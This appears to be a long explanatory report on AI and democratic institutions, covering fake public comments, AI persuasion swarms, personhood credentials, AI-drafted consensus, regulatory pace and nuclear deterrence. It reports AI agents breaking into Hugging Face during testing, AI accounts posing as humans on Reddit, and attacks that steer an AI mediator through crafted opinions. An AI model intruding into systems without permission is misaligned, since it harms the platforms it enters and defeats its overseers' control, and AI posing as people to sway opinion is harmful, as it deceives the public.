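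Effort was never a fair measure of concern, though. A parent with two jobs has more trouble finding a free evening than a pensioner does, and a formal letter is harder for someone still learning the language. AI helps these people take part, but it also makes each letter less informative. Officials who stop trusting letters may rely more on meetings and on people they already know, which would favour professional lobbyists.

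### Fakes before ChatGPT

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million. Its contractors had promised to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but most of the contractors made up people's consent and submitted comments under real names and addresses. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal used software to send 7.7 million comments under made-up names. The commission repealed the rules and said it had considered the arguments in the comments rather than their number.

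Many of these comments repeated the same sentences, which helped researchers spot them. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether a language model could write comments without this repetition. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on old comments about Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A bot then submitted 1,001 comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's plans for the programme, more than half of the 1,810 the government received. When Weiss asked people to tell the bot's comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He told officials which comments were his so that they could remove them.

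Lawmakers seem to have had difficulty telling machine-written mail from mail written by people. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails on six issues, including gun control and schools, to about 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's, and on three issues the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The small gap suggests that few offices were filtering out machine-written mail, though a reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the email was genuine, since some offices answer everything. Today's models write far better than GPT-3.

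### Surges and a disputed campaign

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for sudden increases in the number or complexity of requests to governments. They found 84 that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI, including 58 that officials themselves attributed to it. The affected services include consultations on local planning in Britain, environmental assessments in Germany and energy policy in Japan. In almost every case, people seem to have used AI to write the text and submitted it themselves, so many of the requests probably come from real people with a genuine interest. The dataset cannot show how much AI contributed to the increases, and only some of them began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

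The best-documented recent case of suspected fake comments comes from Southern California, although AI may not have been involved. In June 2025, the region's air-quality board rejected rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Most items on the board's agenda attract only a handful of comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026).

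Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the letter. One email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Even if the five who replied were a random sample, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denies that AI wrote the letters and suggests that people may have forgotten sending them.

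The consultant who ran the campaign said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article. The board voted 7–5, so the emails could have mattered. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* also notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge such rules in court, and that opponents at the meeting worried about the cost of new appliances.

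### Should officials count comments at all?

Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who handled public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that US law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments they receive. Fake comments are less of a threat to an agency that ignores that number, and a useful argument about a rule is just as useful to the agency if a machine wrote it.

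The number of comments still influences news coverage, and until September 2026 anyone could inflate it without AI. People who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main federal website for public comments, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to its public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on one consultation, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

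Some evidence suggests that agencies do read comments for substance. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from the past ten years and used language models to match them to changes in federal rules. Agencies took wording directly from 26% of the comments matched to a newly added provision and 11% of those matched to a modified one, though some of those changes might have happened anyway. But earlier research cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that mass campaigns have had little measurable influence on final rules.

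AI may do more damage by changing what real people write. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models to comment on proposed rules, only 18 to 30% of the feedback matched points that people had made. The models' comments were also less specific than people's, and most of the models agreed most with the government and least with labour unions. If a dairy farmer lets such a model draft her comment, the agency may never learn how the rule would affect her dairy.

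Agencies could use AI to sort the public comments they receive. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes grouping similar comments, so that officials could treat thousands of form letters as a sign of public interest but not as thousands of independent pieces of evidence. This would work for copied text, but it is harder when AI has given each fake comment its own argument and style.

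### Swarms that imitate a public

Online debates have no official who sifts the arguments, so fake participants could do more harm there. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI agents that keep separate identities and memories while working towards a shared goal. The agents would vary what they say, adjust to people's reactions and need little human supervision. People often adopt opinions that others around them seem to hold, so a thousand fake neighbours who appear to agree could persuade them without a good argument.

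Influence operations run by people have often achieved little. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues conjecture that AI could overcome some of the limits of human operators, since agents can work around the clock and test huge numbers of messages.

Simpler versions already exist. Over four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported that no user had suspected that AI wrote them. In April 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a commercial operation had used Claude to run about 100 fake political accounts and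 decide when each should comment or share, though none of their posts went viral.

A newer paper with the same lead author, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), found no clear evidence as of October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It predicts that teams of people and AI will come first. Detecting them will be difficult. Platforms usually catch fake accounts by noticing that they behave too much alike, but genuine protests can also begin with many people suddenly posting the same thing, so a stricter detector would silence some protests.

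### Why independent judgement matters

Fake consensus is harmful partly because a group can be much wiser than its members if they judge independently. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 for votes between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

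Even slightly related mistakes change this result. Let n be the number of voters, p the chance that each is right, and ρ the correlation between any two voters, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The variance of the number of correct votes is np(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ). With 1,001 voters and a correlation of only 0.01, the last factor is 11, so the standard deviation is about 3.3 times what it would be if mistakes were unrelated, and the wrong side wins much more often. The table shows how often the majority is right, using a normal approximation.

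| Each voter is right | Independent voters | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 99.9% | 83% | 62% |
| 60% of the time | Over 99.9% | 97% | 74% |
| 70% of the time | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

If many voters consult the same few AI assistants, their mistakes will become more alike, but each voter may also become better informed. With a correlation of 0.1 between voters' mistakes, raising each voter's accuracy from 55% to 70% raises the chance that the majority is right from 62% to 92%. That is still lower than it would be if the voters were independent and each only 55% accurate.

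Whether a shared adviser helps depends on how well people judge without it. Suppose 100 of the 1,001 voters copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, while the others judge independently. If voters are right 55% of the time on their own, the assistant lowers the majority's accuracy from 99.9% to about 94%, because 100 identical votes can swing the result when the assistant is wrong. If they are right only 51% of the time, the same assistant raises the majority's accuracy from 74% to 90%.

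Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the correlation that shared parties, newspapers and friends already create. Many political disputes also have no right answer because people want different things, so the theorem applies best to questions of fact, such as whether a policy will lower rents.

### If voters could be copied

"One person, one vote" also assumes that nobody can create new voters quickly. A party that tried to win elections by having more children would have to wait about 18 years for them to reach voting age. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider what might happen if AI systems had moral claims like those of people but could copy themselves. If every copy had a vote and the number of copies doubled each day, the copies of a single system would outnumber 50 million human voters after 26 days, and whoever could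 afford the most computers would win the election.

A country could divide one vote among all copies of a system, but copies that later led separate lives might disagree, and each would have almost no say. Limiting copying would preserve the value of each vote, but it would mean controlling who may reproduce. Refusing AI systems the vote would be simplest, but if they were persons, it would violate the premise that persons are political equals.

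All of this is conjecture. No country gives AI systems political rights, and researchers do not know whether any of these systems has experiences or interests of its own. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

### Proving that someone is a person

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and co-authors, describes a way to prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and has no credential yet, then gives them a cryptographic key. A website can verify that a visitor holds a valid key without learning which one. The key produces a different pseudonym on each site, which stops companies from combining their records. The pseudonym stays the same each time the key is used on that site, so its owner cannot open two accounts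 there.

A credential like this would have blocked the student who sent 7.7 million comments. It would not stop people from selling their credentials or pasting in AI-written text. It limits each person to being counted once but cannot show that they put any effort into their comment.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues credentials after scanning people's irises. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong, citing privacy concerns, ordered it to stop collecting scans. Dissidents are especially at risk because a government that issues the credentials could refuse them to its critics or secretly record who received which key. Several issuers would reduce this danger, but one person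 could then collect a credential from each.

Fees and in-person appointments need no new technology, and Schmitz and colleagues find that governments can introduce such obstacles faster than they can expand a service. But fees deter poor applicants as well as spammers. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services before a surge in requests forces governments to use cruder measures.

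### Inviting people instead of counting them

Citizens' assemblies largely avoid fake participants. Organisers invite people at random, choose a group that resembles the population, and bring them together to hear experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

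Such assemblies are expensive, and most people invited decline. France's climate convention of 150 citizens cost more than €5 million. Britain's climate assembly sent invitations to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. Organisers can match the volunteers to the population by age and education, but not by how much they enjoy discussing politics. People outside the assembly have no part in the decision unless a referendum follows.

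Language models could make assemblies cheaper by translating, summarising and moderating discussions. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, says this potential remains largely unrealised and criticises most existing tools for being closer to improved opinion surveys than to deliberation.

### AI that drafts common ground

The best-known attempt to do more than a survey is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes tests of it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the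 winning draft, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show that AI is better than a professional mediator. Participants also had nothing at stake, whereas politicians and interest groups often gain from prolonging a dispute.

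Later trials applied the idea to real disputes. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and co-authors used AI to help more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with them. That level of agreement is impressive given the war in Gaza, but peacebuilders already wanted to find it. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on each other's ideas for the city's future, and AI summarised the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won at least 80% support. Many cities could probably find such agreement on local services, and the exercise didn't require anyone to give anything up.

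*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) objects that LLM tools can bypass the deliberation they summarise. People who argue with each other sometimes change their minds, and those who lose a vote can see how they lost. A model that predicts an acceptable statement can skip the argument, and nobody can fully check how it reached the result. The statement may also win support because it is vague. The objection is weaker against the Habermas Machine, whose users read and criticised the drafts, than against systems that collect opinions once and announce a consensus.

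Lazar and Manuali also worry about using language models to summarise public consultations, because the models tend to report common views and miss rare ones. A rare comment may come from the only respondent the policy would seriously harm. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

AI mediators also create a new target for manipulation. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated participants who word their opinions to push an AI-drafted consensus towards their side. How well these attacks worked depended on how evenly opinion was split and on the attacker's rhetoric. Additional training made the models more resistant. Such manipulation may be harder to notice than bias in a human chair, which the other members can usually see.

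### Delegating the vote

Some researchers want AI to represent each citizen individually. Gudiño-Rosero used data from Brazil's 2022 election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of each volunteer's choices predicted the others better than a simple rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a small sample also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted. The experiment shows that AI can learn something about people's views beyond their party, but the simple rule was easy to beat, and being able to predict someone's choice does not give a model permission to make it for them.

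In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each proposed law, though its owner could step in at any time. She accepts that this would endanger the secrecy of voting, but thinks people care less about political privacy than they used to and might not need it once power is widely shared. Her argument overlooks that the secret ballot is also meant to stop employers or relatives from buying or forcing votes, by making it impossible to check how someone voted. A delegate that stores its owner's opinions would make checking much easier.

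Millions of delegates built on the same few models might also misread a clause of a bill in the same way, which would undermine the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Their owners could correct the mistake only by reading the bill themselves.

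## Can laws, elections and courts keep pace with AI and its makers?

Voters and lawmakers reacted quickly to AI in 2026, but many of the binding rules start in 2027 or later, and governments still depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the newest models. How much this matters depends on whether AI changes society as fast as it improves in tests. It probably does not in hospitals and government offices, because organisations are slow to change, but a cyberattack can happen before they do.

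Democratic government assumes that the world changes slowly enough for voters to judge a government on its record and for the law to catch up with new problems. It also assumes that the state knows more than any private firm and can make firms obey. Neither assumption was ever entirely true. Factories injured workers for decades before parliaments regulated them, and banks have often understood their own risks better than their regulators did.

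### Twelve doublings in one term

Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double twelve times over a four-year term of office, a 4,096-fold increase. If AI could complete a 12-hour task when a government took office, it would be able to complete a task requiring about 25 years of full-time work when that government left.

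That extrapolation may well fail. METR already calls its results above 16 hours unreliable, and no test comes close to measuring tasks that take years. Part of the growth came from companies spending much more on computing power, and they can't keep multiplying that spending forever. AI that speeds up AI research could instead make the growth faster. Even if the trend held, a 4,000-fold increase in task length would not mean 4,000 times as much disruption.

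The table shows when some rules and commitments take effect, and how much longer the tasks AI can complete would be by then if their length kept doubling every four months from early December 2026.

| What happens | When | Legally binding? | Task length, compared with December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the White House accord have external auditors | December 31, 2026 | No | 1.2 times |
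| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | January 1, 2027 | Yes | 1.2 times |
| EU duties for high-risk AI begin | December 2, 2027 | Yes | 8 times |
| Illinois begins requiring independent audits | 2028 | Yes | At least 9 times |
| EU duties begin for high-risk AI built into products | August 2, 2028 | Yes | 32 times |
| Americans elect their next president | November 7, 2028 | Yes | About 55 times |

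The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU postponed them in July, and they will now begin more than six and a half years after the proposal.

American states have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Illinois will also require audits. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national standard for safety reporting.

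Even a new law can quickly become outdated. The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a model as dangerous as today's best could fall below that threshold.

The White House accord was quicker still, but nobody can enforce it. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page document promising internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a review by an independent committee of the board. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies promised to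 hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31.

### An election about AI

The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that voters can respond to AI within months. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Because the poll question combined AI and data centres, some of these respondents may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.

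Turning that vote into law will be harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. Democrats also have not settled who will handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

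Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes the threat of a veto because it may push Congress towards lighter rules that deal with the main dangers without holding back innovation. Lawmakers can do lasting damage by regulating a technology they misunderstand. But a light law can also stay in force too long. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that House members of both parties proposed in June to block state AI laws for three years. Three years would be nine doublings. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The head of a technology industry group replied that state rules already conflict. Some require websites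 to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can keep to do it.

### What governments can see

The companies involved, rather than a regulator, discovered the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, because OpenAI could not report its agents' role before noticing it.

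Congress has also relied on insiders. Senators from both parties began work on an AI safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, according to people who described the talks to the news site Semafor (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). New York's attorney general, who set up an AI enforcement unit in November, has encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward.

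The US government's body for evaluating models, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent changes in the body's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute likewise needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

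New York has launched the country's first state-run AI testing programme, with more than 80 scientists. But it can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. This gap is serious because OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The RAISE Act partly fills the gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

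The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand more. Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of several AI companies to force executives to testify and hand over documents. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, not trying to find out what a model can do. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes an advocate of mandatory audits as saying, "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them."

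AI companies know more than the state about the technology they make, but the state can still compel them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the US government could shut a leading company out of defence work within days. But the government may lack the will to regulate. The Associated Press reports that Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market and essential to global competition. A company does not need to defy a government that wants it to grow. Penalties are also small. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, which a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about every half hour.

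A government that can punish companies but cannot see what they are doing may use its power badly. It could punish a company for political reasons and still miss a dangerous model.

### When nobody can check every decision

The mismatch also affects governments' own use of AI. Suppose software makes ten million benefits decisions a year. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers. At 30 seconds per decision, 50 reviewers could do the job, but they would probably approve almost everything.

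In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, that person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, automatic shutdowns, and monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens.

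Random audits work well for common errors. If 1% of decisions are unlawful, an auditor who checks 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But suppose an official secretly sets the software to refuse claims from the government's critics, who make one claim in every 10,000. The same audit has only a 3% chance of including one of these refusals. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 claims, and would still have to recognise what was wrong.

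Errors in complex software can also be hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that Epic, a health software company, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly detected diagnoses doctors had already made.

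Courts usually act only after somebody has suffered harm, found out why and brought a case. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years, and faster software could harm more people before the first judgment. But one ruling can also correct every later automated decision if the government changes the software.

### Haste favours presidents

A president can sign an order in a day, while a legislature has to debate and a court has to hear both sides. In 2026, federal policy on AI safety came mostly from the White House, including the June order, the September accord and a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. The force, announced in October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and by then the length of the tasks AI can complete could have doubled again.

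Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains why governments may be tempted to go further. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made ordinary American policymaking slow. A president can avoid these delays by declaring an emergency or using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Such powers can outlast the danger that justified them. Terrorist attacks with dynamite, for example, helped the FBI justify expanding its surveillance. But governments sometimes give up such powers. The United States restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s, then dropped most of the restrictions after court rulings and changes by the executive.

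Rapid change might also make voters more willing to accept a strong leader. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Dorrell quotes, notes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao came to power just after periods of enormous change. But those periods also included wars and state collapse. Japan remained a democracy while its economy grew by about 9% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Some economists think AGI could bring growth of 20 to 30% a year, which no country has sustained over the long term. The idea that AI's speed will lead to rule by emergency powers is a conjecture. So far, Trump has acted alone mostly to avoid restricting AI companies, though his government threatened to use the production law against Anthropic.

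### The case that AI is a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the main reply to the fear that institutions will fall hopelessly behind. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it as a tool and its largest effects will take decades. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

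They separate several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work. A model can improve suddenly without speeding up the later stages. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they rearranged their buildings, production lines and staff around it.

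AI faces similar limits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers have to show that AI works in the real world, which is why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, and society limits how fast anyone can experiment on people.

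The essay also disputes the idea that more capable AI will make people powerless. People have always gained power from their tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking its work. They think businesses will want this human control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes, and they think regulators should support it. They favor policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, better cybersecurity and several regulators instead of one. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and those companies would become single points of failure.

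A review in Jotwell, a journal where law professors recommend recent work, points out that this reply does not make laws against present harms, such as deepfakes, premature. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that slow regulation is a problem even if adoption does not speed up. They leave out military AI.

### How the argument held up in 2026

The evidence on work still mostly supports them, since few companies outside software seem to have reorganised around AI. Legislators regulating AI in hiring or medicine probably have more time than the table of doublings suggests.

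The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into their account. They wrote that AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, so the speed of technical progress was not directly relevant. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. The essay also predicts that developers will stop and redesign systems that misbehave. OpenAI did pause some of its training afterwards, which is a reassuring response, but the attack had already harmed others.

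The follow-up essay accepts that attackers are not held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt AI. It answers that defenders can use AI too, and that governments should help schools, hospitals and power grids do so. This is sensible, but it depends on governments acting competently and soon, which the essay says the American government is bad at.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since partly tested this. AI beat expert persuaders, but participants lost at most part of a small bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that small gifts to charity are little evidence of whether people can be persuaded to do something dangerous.

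Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think the real test is still to come. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that today's limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development already relies on AI and will probably automate gradually. But adoption barriers are lowest inside AI companies, which already use AI heavily to write code, so any self-improvement could begin there long before most of the economy has changed. *AI is not normal technology*, another critique, agrees that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make the technology normal. Rapid self-improvement remains a conjecture, though slow adoption elsewhere does not rule it out.

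### Slowing AI down or speeding government up

If institutions can't keep up, one answer is to slow AI down. Amodei called for this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement within the industry on pace, and international cooperation. Members of Congress have suggested compulsory "kill switches" and a ban on superintelligence, and one incoming member wants a pause in AI development.

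Even a partial slowdown would make a large difference. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 64-fold in a four-year term instead of 4,096-fold. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government could not restrict powerful AI for long without ever stricter controls, because freely available models are just months behind the best ones. They accept, though, that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Leading companies may also have selfish reasons to support restrictions. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that they could use safety rules to keep out competitors.

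The other answer is to speed government up. Many people already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because official guidance is complicated, and governments could offer a reliable service themselves. New York City released its chatbot before it was ready, and the chatbot told businesses to break the law. But if governments move too slowly, private companies may take over basic public services and be less accountable for them.

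AI could help legislators draft bills and compare evidence, but it can't do their persuading for them. Campaigners already use AI to draft ballot measures and gather signatures. The political scientist David Altman fears this will produce a system "more efficient than legitimate", according to the Journal of Democracy's *AI’s Democracy Dilemma*. Voters might face more proposals than they have time to understand.

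Lawmakers can also write rules in advance that machines apply immediately. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. A similar rule could require developers to cut off an AI agent as soon as it enters a computer system without permission. Lawmakers could debate the rule for as long as they needed, and the cutoff would still work in seconds, provided that someone outside the company had tested it.

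## Does deterrence still keep great powers from attacking each other?

No court can stop one great power from attacking another. The main restraint since 1945 has been fear of nuclear retaliation, and AI has not removed it. Missile submarines remain very hard to find, and AI hacking so far falls far short of disabling a nuclear arsenal. But a country with a very large lead in AI might one day be able to disable a rival's arsenal, and rivals who expect this might act dangerously well before then. Using machines in place of soldiers could also weaken a separate restraint, voters' reluctance to lose their own soldiers.

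### How retaliation keeps the peace

A country that could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack could threaten that rival without fear of nuclear retaliation. The rival would know this and might fire first in a crisis, before it lost its weapons. The ability to strike back after such an attack, known as a second-strike capability, removes both dangers, so it matters more than the number of warheads. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

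Deterrence also limits what strong countries can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot simply dictate terms to it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to take the greater risk.

No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, although Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. The view that the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second strike) keeps the peace is an inference from this history, and trade, memories of the world wars and luck may also have helped.

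### Finding ten submarines at once

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 90%, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%. On average, one submarine escapes, and it can carry up to 200 warheads.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an attacker expects to gain from a first strike if the prize is worth more than (I + (1−π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of preparing it. The table applies this formula to the submarines, with I set to zero.

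| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | How large the prize must be, compared with the damage from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, independently | 0.1% | About 1,000 times |
| 90%, independently | 35% | 1.9 times |
| 99%, independently | 90% | 0.1 times |
| 50%, independently, plus a 10% chance of a breakthrough that exposes them all | 10% | 8.9 times |

The last row shows why independence matters. A new sensor that works against one submarine will probably work against every other submarine of the same design. A 10% chance of such a breakthrough raises the odds of finding any particular submarine only from 50% to 55%, but it makes finding all ten about a hundred times as likely. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapons, since a breakthrough against submarines would not stop missiles in silos.

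An attacker would also have to trust the breakthrough without being able to rehearse the attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

### What physics allows

Seawater blocks radar, so anyone hunting submarines depends mostly on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of underwater sound offers a real, though gradual, improvement. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) had expressed more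 concern that nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable.

A country can also lose some of this protection without losing its deterrent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but the Soviet Union still had its land-based missiles to deter an attack.

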